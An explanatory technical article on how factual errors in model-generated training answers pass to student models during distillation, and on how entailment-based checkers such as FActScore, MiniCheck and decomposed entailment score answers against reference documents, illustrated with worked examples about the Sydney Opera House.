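# Factual errors in model-generated answers used as training data, and their effect on later tasks

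## How a model's answers become another model's training data

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After this training, the model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the need for further training with the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, may produce more questions, about Germany and Italy. Developers then train the model on examples, each a prompt followed by the kind of answer they want.

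People used to write the example answers that models were trained on. Lambert judges that generated answers have since "largely won", because strong models write better answers than most people can supply in bulk, except on the hardest reasoning problems. The datasets have grown as a result. Alpaca, an early generated set from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about ten million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has over a million prompts and about ten billion tokens. Nobody proofreads a dataset that large, and some of its answers are false or out of date.

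The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. Transferring ability this way is called distillation. The teacher is usually larger, and the goal is a cheaper model that does nearly as well. The student can also be a copy of the teacher, so that the model trains on its own output.

### One question, from teacher to student

Suppose a company wants a small model for a travel app. It sends a long list of questions to a large commercial model, including "When did the Sydney Opera House open, and who designed it?" The large model replies, "The Sydney Opera House, designed by the Danish architect Jørn Utzon, opened in 1975." The architect is correct, but the building opened in 1973.

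The company can then check the answer, if it wants to pay for that. One option is to use a model as a judge. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) includes a prompt for such a judge, which tells it to look for errors such as incorrect facts, dates and numbers, but also to lean toward acceptance when unsure. A date that is two years off could easily get through. The company could instead ask the teacher the same question several times and keep only stable answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists this among methods for checking correctness. It removes guesses, but not a mistake that the teacher makes every time. The company could also compare the answer with a reference document, such as the Wikipedia article on the building, using a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text supports another.

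Some filters mostly measure something else. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, score each answer from one to five on how well it addresses the query and keep those that get at least four. "1975" addresses the query perfectly well. (In their pipeline the answers come from documents, and they report that the judge in practice also throws out answers with no basis in the source.)

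If the answer passes, the company adds it to a few hundred thousand others, trains the student on all of them, and puts the student into the app. The student's job in the app is the downstream task, and the effect of the error depends a good deal on what that job is. If the student answers tourists' questions, it may give them the wrong year, 1975. But its job might instead be to write search queries. When a tourist reading about the Opera House asks "how old was he then?", the student has to produce "How old was Jørn Utzon when the Sydney Opera House opened?", which doesn't contain the wrong year.

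Bitton, Cohen-Ganor and colleagues (2023) worked on almost exactly this second task in *q2d*. Their teacher model wrote whole conversations, including the replies before the final question. They called these replies intermediate answers, and asked whether they were correct and how their correctness affected downstream results. The term is also useful for any other answer that a model produces partway through a pipeline and that a later step uses as a training target, an input or a test key.

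### What training does with a false target

The training step in the example is supervised fine-tuning: further training of an already trained model on pairs of prompts and target answers. It minimises a loss, which *TruthRL* (2025) gives in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $\mathcal{D}$ the training set and $\theta$ the student's adjustable numbers. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of each token of the target, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers use the same loss in the first round of training. According to Lambert, the main differences are that the loss here excludes the prompt's tokens, so the student learns only from the answers, and that the steps are typically ten to a hundred times smaller.

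*TruthRL* calls $y$ the "ground-truth response", a standard term that is a little misleading because no term in the formula depends on whether $y$ is true. If the target contains 1975, training treats 1975 as correct even if that is wrong.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, after the words "opened in", the student gives the correct year, 1973, a probability of 0.60 and the incorrect year, 1975, a probability of 0.02 (treating each year as one token). With 1975 as the target, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$. With 1973 it would have been $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.5$. One training step pushes up the target's raw score, the number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to one minus the target's probability ($1 - 0.02 = 0.98$). It pushes down every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability, so the correct year takes 0.60 of the total downward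 push of 0.98.

A single training update with a small step size may not change the model much. If the same false date recurs across the data (a systematic error), the updates add up, whereas updates from scattered errors, such as 1971 in one answer and 1978 in another, partly offset each other.

The loss measures how improbable the target was for this student, and an unfamiliar true answer can be as improbable as a false one. If the target is true but the student had given it a probability of only 0.02, the loss is again 3.9 and the push is again 0.98.

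*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes two intertwined signals in target answers. The examples teach the student how to answer, and they require it to make factual claims while doing so. A student that trains only on confident answers gets no practice in declining to answer. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study in which people play the part of a model in training, illustrates how a student learns from target answers. In one exercise, participants read a demonstration suggesting that New York was once considered a US capital (it was, until 1790), and then get the question "What is the capital of the USA?" The exercise scores New York as correct because it matches the demonstration.

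What the student learns also depends on how much of the teacher's output is available. When developers can read the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match the whole distribution. If the teacher assigns 0.50 to 1975 and 0.45 to 1973, the student learns to assign similar probabilities. Commercial models usually return only text. In that case, as van Duijn and colleagues show, the target is reduced to the single token the teacher produced, and distillation becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. A student trained on the answer 1975 then gets no indication that the teacher gave 1973 almost the same probability.

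### Where intermediate answers enter

The travel app used a list of questions that somebody already had. Model-written answers get into training and testing by several other routes:

- In Self-Instruct, a widely used method, a model starts from a small set of human-written tasks, invents new ones and then answers them as well.
- A harder question may need the answer to a simpler one first, as "How old is the current US president?" needs a name before it can have an age, and a wrong name ruins the age.
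- Reasoning steps can serve as targets, and a method such as STaR, which keeps a chain of steps when it ends in the correct answer, can let a false step through if the conclusion comes out right anyway.
- A model can turn documents into question-answer pairs, which Patel and colleagues did more than a billion times, requiring that at least 80 percent of each answer be text from the document.
- The teacher can write the test too, answer key included, and then an error in the key counts against a student that gets the question right.

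### Four faults that look alike

People call an answer "wrong" for at least four reasons, and disputes about how bad answers affect student models depend on which reason they mean. Suppose the teacher model writes a longer answer about the Opera House, and the company checks it against a short encyclopedia summary from 2021. The results for four claims from that answer might be as follows.

| Claim | True today? | In the 2021 summary? | Could the student already recall it? |
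|---|---|---|---|
| The building opened in 1975 | No | No, the summary has 1973 | No, the student had 1973 |
| More than a million tiles cover the roof | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| The Concert Hall is closed for renovation | No, it reopened in 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| The design competition drew 233 entries | Yes | Yes | No |

The opening date is a plain factual error, a claim that is false of the world at the time someone uses it.

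The claim about the tiles is true, but the document does not support it, so a checker that has only the document cannot tell it from an invention. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats hallucination and factual error as separate properties. Under its scheme, a model that gives Paris as the capital of France and adds, unasked, that the city is known for the Eiffel Tower has produced something "hallucinated but factual". Becker and colleagues instead reserve the word "hallucination" for claims that contradict real-world facts. In what follows, the word means a fluent claim that the model's evidence does not support, whether or not the claim is true.

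The Concert Hall claim is outdated, meaning that it was accurate until the facts changed. Wang and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, answered that Russia had not attacked Kyiv. Under the definition above, an outdated claim is a factual error once someone relies on it. It deserves a separate name because a check that would catch other errors can miss it if the reference document is as old as the teacher's knowledge. An outdated claim can also become accurate again. In 2023, Bitton and colleagues gave "How old is Donald Trump" as an outdated way to ask about the current president's age and "How old is Joe Biden?" as the right one, but since January 2025 the reverse has been true.

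The 233 entries contain no errors, but this student model did not know them. In this research, a model knows a claim if it reproduces the claim reliably when asked about it in several ways. Becker and colleagues note that this does not depend on whether evidence supports the claim, so a model's false beliefs also count as known. They estimated how often training answers contain claims a model doesn't know, using 3,468 conversation openings with answers from human volunteers. For each claim that required factual knowledge, they asked a four-billion-parameter model five questions and sampled two answers to each. By their test, the model could recall about 79 percent of the claims. It could not reliably reproduce the other fifth or so, true or not, and no teacher model's mistakes were involved because people had written the answers.

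A remedy for one of these faults can miss the others or remove harmless details along with the error. Filtering against the 2021 summary would remove the false date, but also the harmless detail about the tiles. It would keep the statement that the Concert Hall is closed and the unfamiliar competition figure.

### Three views of the damage

Some researchers hold that students repeat their teachers' errors. *It's All Training* (2026) argues that the teacher's hallucinations propagate to the student when nothing ties the generated text to a verified source. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a judge model found factual errors in 15.09 percent of the documents from one generation pipeline, and still in 8.65 percent after the pipeline had more source data to learn from. Others think that moderate error rates do little harm. When Bitton and colleagues replaced every human answer in their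 training conversations with a generated one, the student's score at writing search queries fell by only 1.5 points, and Lambert notes that later stages of training can recover from some noise in the fine-tuning data. Still others think unfamiliar content is the bigger danger, even when it is true. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that teaching a model new facts can increase its errors about facts it already held, and in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) students did better with generated answers that the model itself judged true than with factual gold-standard text. These positions lead to different predictions about whether filtering answers against reference documents produces a better student, whether false answers damage behaviour beyond the facts they concern, whether errors build up when each student becomes the next teacher,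 and how much a good test score means when the answer key contains the same mistakes as the training data.

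## How natural language inference scores an answer against a reference document

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it does neither. To check a teacher model's answer, a developer uses the reference document as the premise and a claim from the answer as the hypothesis. A reference that dates the opening of the Sydney Opera House to 1973 entails "The Opera House opened in the 1970s", contradicts "The Opera House opened in 1975", and is neutral toward a claim about how many tiles cover the roof.

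The verdict shows whether the document supports the claim, and only indirectly whether the claim is true. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases the test as whether an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, the claim is true. A false claim therefore passes if the document contains the same error.

### From an answer to a score

A checker usually starts by splitting the answer into claims, because a single sentence can contain both supported and unsupported ones. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 atomic facts, and about 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

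A language model normally splits the answer into claims, and it can hide errors from the check by correcting them as it does so. For example, it may replace a wrong year with the right one. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) therefore instruct the model to copy every claim exactly, however implausible.

How an answer is split also determines the number of claims, and so the weight of each one. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example from SAFE, an earlier method, which extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the time and place that identify it, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. The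 splitter also gets up to three sentences before each sentence and one after it, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories.

The checker then needs the passages that bear on each claim. It can use all of a short reference but has to search a longer one. Song and colleagues send the claim to Google as a query and keep up to ten results. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, cut a Wikipedia article and up to twenty web documents into passages of at most 500 characters and keep the ten most relevant to the claim. If the search misses the right passage, a claim that the reference supports will look unsupported.

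The NLI model then takes one passage and one claim at a time. For passage $i$ and claim $j$, it returns three probabilities that add up to one: $E_{ij}$ for entailment (the entailment score), $C_{ij}$ for contradiction and $N_{ij}$ for neutral. The number of comparisons grows quickly. *MiniCheck* (2024) calculates that the biographies in the FActScore study, which are 110 to 150 words long, contain 26 to 41 facts each and so require 130 to 205 checks with five passages per fact.

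The last step combines the probabilities. A common rule takes, for each claim, the highest entailment score over all passages, and then averages over the $T$ claims:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\max_i E_{ij}$$

The rule takes the maximum across passages because one passage is enough to support a claim, even if the others are about something else. It comes from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), which used it to check summaries sentence by sentence.

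Alternatively, the checker turns each claim into a yes or a no. A claim counts as supported if its highest entailment score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. With $S$ supported claims,

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{S}{T}$$

FActScore is this fraction, averaged over all the answers in which the model did not decline to respond. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind it: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. The second assumption is convenient but crude, because a biography that gets a person's profession wrong loses as much as one that misdates a minor award.

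### A worked example

Suppose the teacher writes a short biography of the Opera House's architect:

> Jørn Utzon was a Danish architect born in Copenhagen, the son of a naval architect. He won the competition to design the Sydney Opera House in 1957 and received the Pritzker Prize in 1999.

The reference consists of three sentences:

1. Jørn Utzon (1918–2008) was a Danish architect born in Copenhagen.
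2. In 1957 Utzon won the competition to design the Sydney Opera House.
3. Utzon received the Pritzker Prize, an award for architects, in 2003.

The answer contains five claims. One gives the wrong year for the prize. Another, about Utzon's father, is true but does not appear in the reference. Each cell in the table gives the entailment probability, then the contradiction probability, and the remainder is the neutral probability. The numbers are invented, but a good NLI model would produce similar ones.

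| Claim | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Highest entailment | Supported at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon was a Danish architect | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Utzon was born in Copenhagen | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Utzon won the Opera House competition in 1957 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Utzon received the Pritzker Prize in 1999 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 0.02 | No |
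| Utzon's father was a naval architect | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.04 | No |

The averaged score is $(0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 + 0.02 + 0.04)/5 = 0.594$, and factual precision is $3/5 = 0.60$. The two are close here because every claim scores far from the threshold. They can differ more when scores are near the threshold, because claims at 0.49 and 0.51 contribute almost the same to the average, but only the second counts as supported.

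Neither number distinguishes the false claim from the missing one, because their highest entailment scores are nearly equal, at 0.02 and 0.04. An answer with two harmless extras and no errors would also get 0.60. The contradiction probabilities separate the two claims, at 0.95 for the prize and 0.05 for the father, so a developer can correct the year and look up the father in another source. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) includes a second lookup of this kind in its checker for medical text, which checks claims against Wikipedia if they fail against the source document.

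Precision also favors short answers. If the teacher had written only "Jørn Utzon was a Danish architect", the precision would have been 1.0. To correct for this, Song and colleagues define recall as $S/K$, capped at 1, where $K$ is the median number of claims in the answers that different models give to the same kind of question. Their final score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If $K$ were 6, the Utzon biography would have a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.55.

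Giordano and Razniewski measure recall more directly by reversing the NLI check. The model's answer becomes the premise, each fact in the reference becomes a hypothesis, and recall is the share of reference facts that the answer entails. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 82.7 percent but a recall of only 8.9 percent, while the larger GPT-5.4 had a precision of 67.1 percent and a recall of 26.4 percent.

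### Contradicted and merely absent

Many published scores merge contradiction and neutral. This does little harm for summaries, because a summary should contain only what is in its source, so an addition is a fault even when it is true. When Laban and colleagues used the contradiction probability alongside the entailment probability to find faulty summaries, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point and sometimes fell.

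No reference contains everything that is true, so a claim it doesn't support may still be true. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model answers against search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 percent. Since contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. This simplifies the classifier, but the 144 claims in that category (45 percent of the total) are easy to mistake for errors, even though the search results contradicted only nine of them.

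Some of the rest were doubtless false. The absence of a claim from a document can be evidence against it if the document would normally mention the matter. Min and colleagues looked at thirty claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, that their annotators had marked as not supported by Wikipedia. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted thirteen of them. For another seven, the annotators had to read the whole page and find no support. One answer listed *Cleopatra* among an actress's notable films, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. An NLI model that works through one sentence at a time would call each sentence on those pages neutral, because its score doesn't depend on what a complete page should contain.

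### Whole document or single sentences

The simplest check gives the NLI model the whole document and the whole answer at once. In an example from Laban and colleagues, this method gave a three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91, even though the source did not support the last sentence. When the model instead compared each summary sentence with each document sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. These average 0.67, and the 0.04 corresponds to the unsupported sentence.

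The likely reason is that standard NLI datasets consist mostly of sentence pairs, so a long premise is unlike most of what the model was trained on. With a model trained on one such dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good summaries and on faulty ones) from 56.4 to 70.3 percent. When the model had also been trained on VitaminC, a second dataset, it reached 72.1 percent on whole texts, and splitting both added nothing. Under the same max-and-mean rule, that model did best, at 73.1 percent, when it compared the whole document with single summary sentences. Splitting the summary therefore still helped a little, while splitting the document had mainly made up for a weakness in the first model.

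Splitting the document into sentences can also make a checker reject correct claims. For example, the claim "Utzon won the competition before turning forty" depends on both his year of birth, given in sentence 1 of the reference, and the year he won, given in sentence 2. The two sentences together entail the claim, but neither does alone, so a checker that works sentence by sentence would mark it as unsupported.

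Larger pieces are a compromise. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how AlignScore, a checker from 2023, cuts the document into chunks of about 350 tokens. AlignScore then applies the same max-and-mean rule. Oukelmoun and colleagues divide the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks, and compare each claim with all of them. The small chunks make a fact stated in a single sentence easier to detect, while the large ones keep together the text needed for inferences across paragraphs.

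### What to do when passages disagree

Taking the maximum entailment score across passages works well as long as the passages agree. Suppose the claim is "The Concert Hall is closed for renovation", and the reference includes an old passage that says so and a newer one that reports the reopening. The old passage gives the maximum score, so the claim counts as supported.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two other rules. The conservative rule marks a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it, and otherwise as entailed if at least one sentence supports it. The average rule leaves out the neutral sentences and averages the rest, so the Concert Hall claim would fall somewhere in the middle. Giordano and Razniewski tell their judge to label such a claim neutral. The same claim and passages can therefore be scored as supported,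 contradicted, undecided or halfway, depending on a rule that readers of the final score may never see.

The conservative rule rejects more correct claims as the document gets longer. If an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction for one irrelevant sentence in a hundred, and these mistakes are independent, a correct claim checked against a hundred such sentences has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Taking the maximum errs in the opposite direction, because more passages mean more chances of a spuriously high entailment score. Laban and colleagues recognised that their rule depended too heavily on extreme values. In a second version, they replaced the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of scores for each sentence, and balanced accuracy on their benchmark rose from 72.1 to 74.4 percent.

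The method of Oukelmoun and colleagues, decomposed entailment, keeps both extremes and subtracts one from the other. For claim $c$ and chunks $k$,

$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

The two maxima can come from different chunks. In the Utzon example, with the three sentences as chunks, the supported claims score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, the false date scores −0.93, and the father's profession scores −0.01. A score near zero means the document doesn't address the claim, and a strongly negative score means the document contradicts it. The method also records which chunk produced each probability, so a person can find the sentence behind a score.

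The method loses most of this distinction when it scores the whole answer. It calculates a hallucination score by subtracting the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1, but sets the score to 1 if any claim scores zero or less. The false date rightly triggers that rule, but the father's profession, at −0.01, would trigger it too. Even if that claim had scored +0.01 and the date had been right, the geometric mean would be about 0.38 and the hallucination score 0.62, still above the cut-off of 0.5.

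The authors chose this deliberately, with auditing in mind, because one bad statement can ruin a report. On a set of news summaries, their method caught at least 96 percent of the unfaithful ones, compared with 52 percent for the same NLI model applied to whole documents, but it raised more false alarms. The method changed both the splitting and the chunking, so the gain could come from either. An average, by contrast, can hide a serious error. If one of an answer's forty claims is seriously false, its factual precision is still 0.975, and a developer who keeps every answer above 0.9 would keep it.

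### Which model does the checking

The earliest attempts used small NLI classifiers with little success. Laban and colleagues cite one that reached 52 percent accuracy on faulty summaries, barely better than chance. They showed that such classifiers become useful once the pieces of text are the right size. Earlier studies had often compared the average scores of whole systems with human ratings, which does not show whether any single verdict is right. *TRUE* (2022) put human-annotated texts from many tasks into one format so that researchers could test individual verdicts. SummaC's max-and-mean rule was among the top methods on that benchmark, according to *TrueTeacher* (2023), alongside a much larger model trained on adversarial NLI examples. AlignScore then expanded the training data to 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering and paraphrase.

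Checkers built specifically for this task came next. MiniCheck treats standard NLI data as too easy and uses GPT-4 to write harder examples. Each example starts with a claim, which is split into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. It then writes a document containing all of these sentences, and a second document with one sentence left out. The two documents are nearly the same, but only the first supports the claim, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by matching words.

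The result was a model with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. It labels text only as supported or unsupported, because contradictions were rare in the benchmark its developers used. It also checks whole sentences without splitting them first. Si and colleagues later confirmed that splitting makes little difference to current checkers' results: across ten models, including GPT-5.2, it changed the average result by half a point or less. Measuring factual precision still requires splitting the answer, because the measure depends on counting individual claims.

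The third option is to ask a large language model, as FActScore's automatic version does. It retrieves Wikipedia passages, appends the claim and the question "True or False?", and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". If the model returns only text, it looks for either word in the reply. Chen and colleagues found that numerical scores worked better than true-or-false verdicts and that averaging several replies helped, but that asking the model to reason first or to highlight its evidence made no reliable difference.

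They also compared large models with small NLI classifiers as scorers on FActScore biographies. The classifier that took the whole reference at once did as well as the large models or better, and they estimated that it reduced computation more than a hundredfold. Their estimates for a single pass give a factor of about 29 against the large model that needs the least computation, so the higher figure requires a bigger model as the scorer or several replies per claim. Either saving is large for a dataset of a million answers.

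Small classifiers score lower than larger models on harder and more varied material. Si and colleagues compared checkers on twelve tasks, using F1 averaged over the two verdicts. The mean scores were 75.6 for AlignScore, 80.7 for a later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, 86.1 for GPT-5.2, and 86.4 for their own FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that also explains its verdicts. Checking 1,200 claims cost about ten cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

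All three kinds of checker are in use in 2026. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as its model. Giordano and Razniewski tried seven models as judges and chose Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model, which returns all three NLI verdicts. Oukelmoun and colleagues use a classifier with 435 million parameters that fits on a consumer graphics card. SummaC and AlignScore are now used mostly for comparison. The procedure from the early work is still in use, as is FActScore's fraction of supported claims, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) reimplemented as open-source software.

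### Checking an answer before it is finished

All of these methods start from a complete answer, and by then a false date may have led to further false sentences. In principle, a checker could intervene at the token where the error begins. Ordinary NLI models are bad at this because they are trained on complete sentences, and it isn't clear what it means for a document to entail half a sentence.

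*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) defines a document as entailing an unfinished text if the document entails some sensible completion of that text. With the Utzon reference, "Utzon received the Pritzker Prize in" passes because "2003" would complete it correctly. "Utzon received the Pritzker Prize in 1999" fails, as does every continuation of it.

The definition also makes training data easy to produce. The researchers took summaries in which people or GPT-4 had marked the first unsupported phrase. They labeled every beginning that stops before the phrase as entailed and every beginning that includes the whole phrase as not entailed. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on these examples. On a test set of machine-written summaries, it detected unsupported beginnings with an F1 of 47.6, compared with 33.3 for MiniCheck. The hardest cases were beginnings that covered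 less than a third of the sentence, on which it scored 27.0, compared with 4.9 for the same model without this training.

The checker can then steer the writing. At each step, the writing model has a raw score $\ell_i$ for every candidate token $i$, and the checker estimates the probability $p_i$ that the document entails the text with that token added. If $p_i$ is below 0.5, the raw score changes to

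$$\ell_i + \lambda \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is negative whenever $p_i$ is below one half. If the checker gives "1999" a probability of 0.1, the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, which makes the token nine times less likely relative to the candidates that the checker left alone. Tokens above 0.5 keep their scores, so the checker never pushes the model toward any particular wording.

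With this steering, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote news summaries in which the article supported 87.0 percent of sentences, up from 81.5 percent, and took about 1.4 times as long. A three-billion-parameter model rose from 76.2 to 82.4 percent, slightly above the unsteered larger model. These percentages come from MiniCheck, an entailment model that might well give high scores to text steered by another entailment model. GPT-4.1 also rated the steered summaries higher, but it rated the steered smaller model slightly below the unsteered larger one. An older approach, which completes the whole summary for every candidate token before checking it, ran about 26 times slower on average.

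A teacher that writes answers from a document could use the same method to avoid some false claims before they reach a dataset. But the developer needs access to the teacher's raw token scores, which rules out commercial models that return only text. The checker also has only two verdicts, so if the reference doesn't mention Utzon's father, the checker will steer the teacher away from "naval architect" much as it does from "1999".

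## How far entailment scores can be trusted

A factual precision of 0.60 summarises many separate verdicts, and the model that gives them makes mistakes. Researchers test such checkers mainly by planting errors in good answers to see whether the score falls, or by reviewing the verdicts by hand to work out why some are wrong.

### Planting errors in steps

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, planted errors in answers to 100 questions from Google searches. The answers were short and drawn mostly from Wikipedia, and a language model first reworded each one without changing its content. A parser then marked facts such as dates and quantities, skipping any that overlapped with the question, and a language model ranked them by importance. The researchers kept roughly the top 80 percent and divided them into four groups, each a mix of major and minor facts.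 A model then replaced one group after another with plausible falsehoods, giving each question five versions of its answer, from fully correct to mostly wrong. In an answer about American Independence Day, the first faulty version moves the date from July 4 to August 5, the second also changes 1776 to 1781, and by the last the colonies are leaving Spanish rule.

A good checker should score each version lower than the one before. The researchers correlated the scores with the level of error, so the ideal correlation is −1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures how well they follow the right order.

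| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B splits the answer, small NLI model gives the verdicts | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits the answer, small NLI model gives the verdicts | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| RAGAS (a software toolkit) with GPT-4o-mini for both steps | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The judges received the correct answer alongside the faulty one and gave a whole-number rating from one to five. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.74 as a judge, but −0.83 when it only split the answer into claims and the NLI model gave the verdicts.

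The test favors the pipelines, though, because the five versions differ in how many facts are false and a pipeline calculates its score by counting claims. A judge that marks an answer down heavily for one wrong date, and only a little more for the next three, gets a weaker correlation even if its judgments are sound. The judges were also fairly small models by today's standards, and none was newer than early 2025.

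Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak found a smaller gap between the two approaches in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026). On text written from source documents, a small entailment model found 92.7 percent of the errors, while a language-model judge with the same documents found 91.5 percent and raised more false alarms. On summaries, which reword their source, the entailment model's balanced accuracy was only 52.2 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Laban and colleagues had reached 74.4 percent on their own benchmark of summaries, so the failure may be specific to this model or this data.

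Access to the source document affected accuracy more than the choice of judge did. Three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

The planted-error test also gives every checker an ideal reference, the original answer. It covers everything in the faulty versions, and the checker doesn't have to search for it. A developer who checks a teacher model's answers against Wikipedia has to find the relevant passages, which may not cover every claim.

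### Why verdicts are wrong

Giordano and Razniewski analysed by hand their NLI judge's verdicts on statements by 20 models. The judge labelled 7.0 percent of the statements contradicted and 43.8 percent neutral. The researchers attribute the contradictions to real errors by the models. For example, one model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia gives 1970. They attribute the neutral verdicts to limits of the benchmark, such as passages that the search missed.

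That is probably too favorable to the models. The share of neutral verdicts ranged from 14.9 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 76.2 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Both models wrote about the same subjects and the judge used the same reference texts, so some of that gap must come from what the models wrote. Gemma may have included more obscure facts or made up more claims, and a neutral verdict doesn't distinguish between the two.

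The simplest cause of a false verdict is a search that misses the relevant passage. One model-generated answer placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat. The ten retrieved passages gave its location only as Kolkata, of which Rajarhat is a locality, so the judge labelled the claim "neutral". The missing detail may well have been elsewhere in the reference texts. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11 percent of the source, it still found 98 percent of the errors that it found with the whole text. When they removed only those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. The judge raised more false alarms with another item's source (20.9 per error-free answer) than with no source at all (12.4).

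Even a perfect search cannot find what the reference leaves out. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 20 web documents per subject, and estimated that these held 55 percent of the information in 50 documents and 41 percent of that in 200. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same biographies twice with the same verifier, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. An untrained Llama model's precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 percent, and the ranking of the models changed. Some of the drop may come from the search within Wikipedia, which matched keywords in windows of 25 words, rather than from gaps in the articles.

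A model answer written by a person can be a poor reference for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a human-written summary of a news article and asked it to check other summaries of that article. It flagged 85 percent of the correct sentences, compared with 31 percent when it had the article instead. A faithful sentence can cover something that the human writer left out. When the judge had both texts, it still flagged 70 percent. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

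A checker can also miss a match when the wording differs but the meaning is the same. Giordano and Razniewski describe a model that called the Ramal de Braga, in Portugal, a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length. Their judge marked the reference fact that it is a branch line as not covered, because no statement used those words. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2025 finding of the opposite error, in which AlignScore and MiniCheck give higher scores when someone appends empty phrases such as "the document discusses".

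Finally, the checker may be right and the human label wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of labelled summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, and had two people review cases where the models and the label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71 percent of the time on QAGS-C and 87 percent on SummEval. Both models had flagged an error in 34 of the reviewed SummEval summaries that were labelled sound, and the reviewers confirmed all 34. Sound summaries can also be labelled as hallucinations, because SummEval's summaries count as sound only if three experts each give full marks for consistency, and a single four out of five is enough to fail one.

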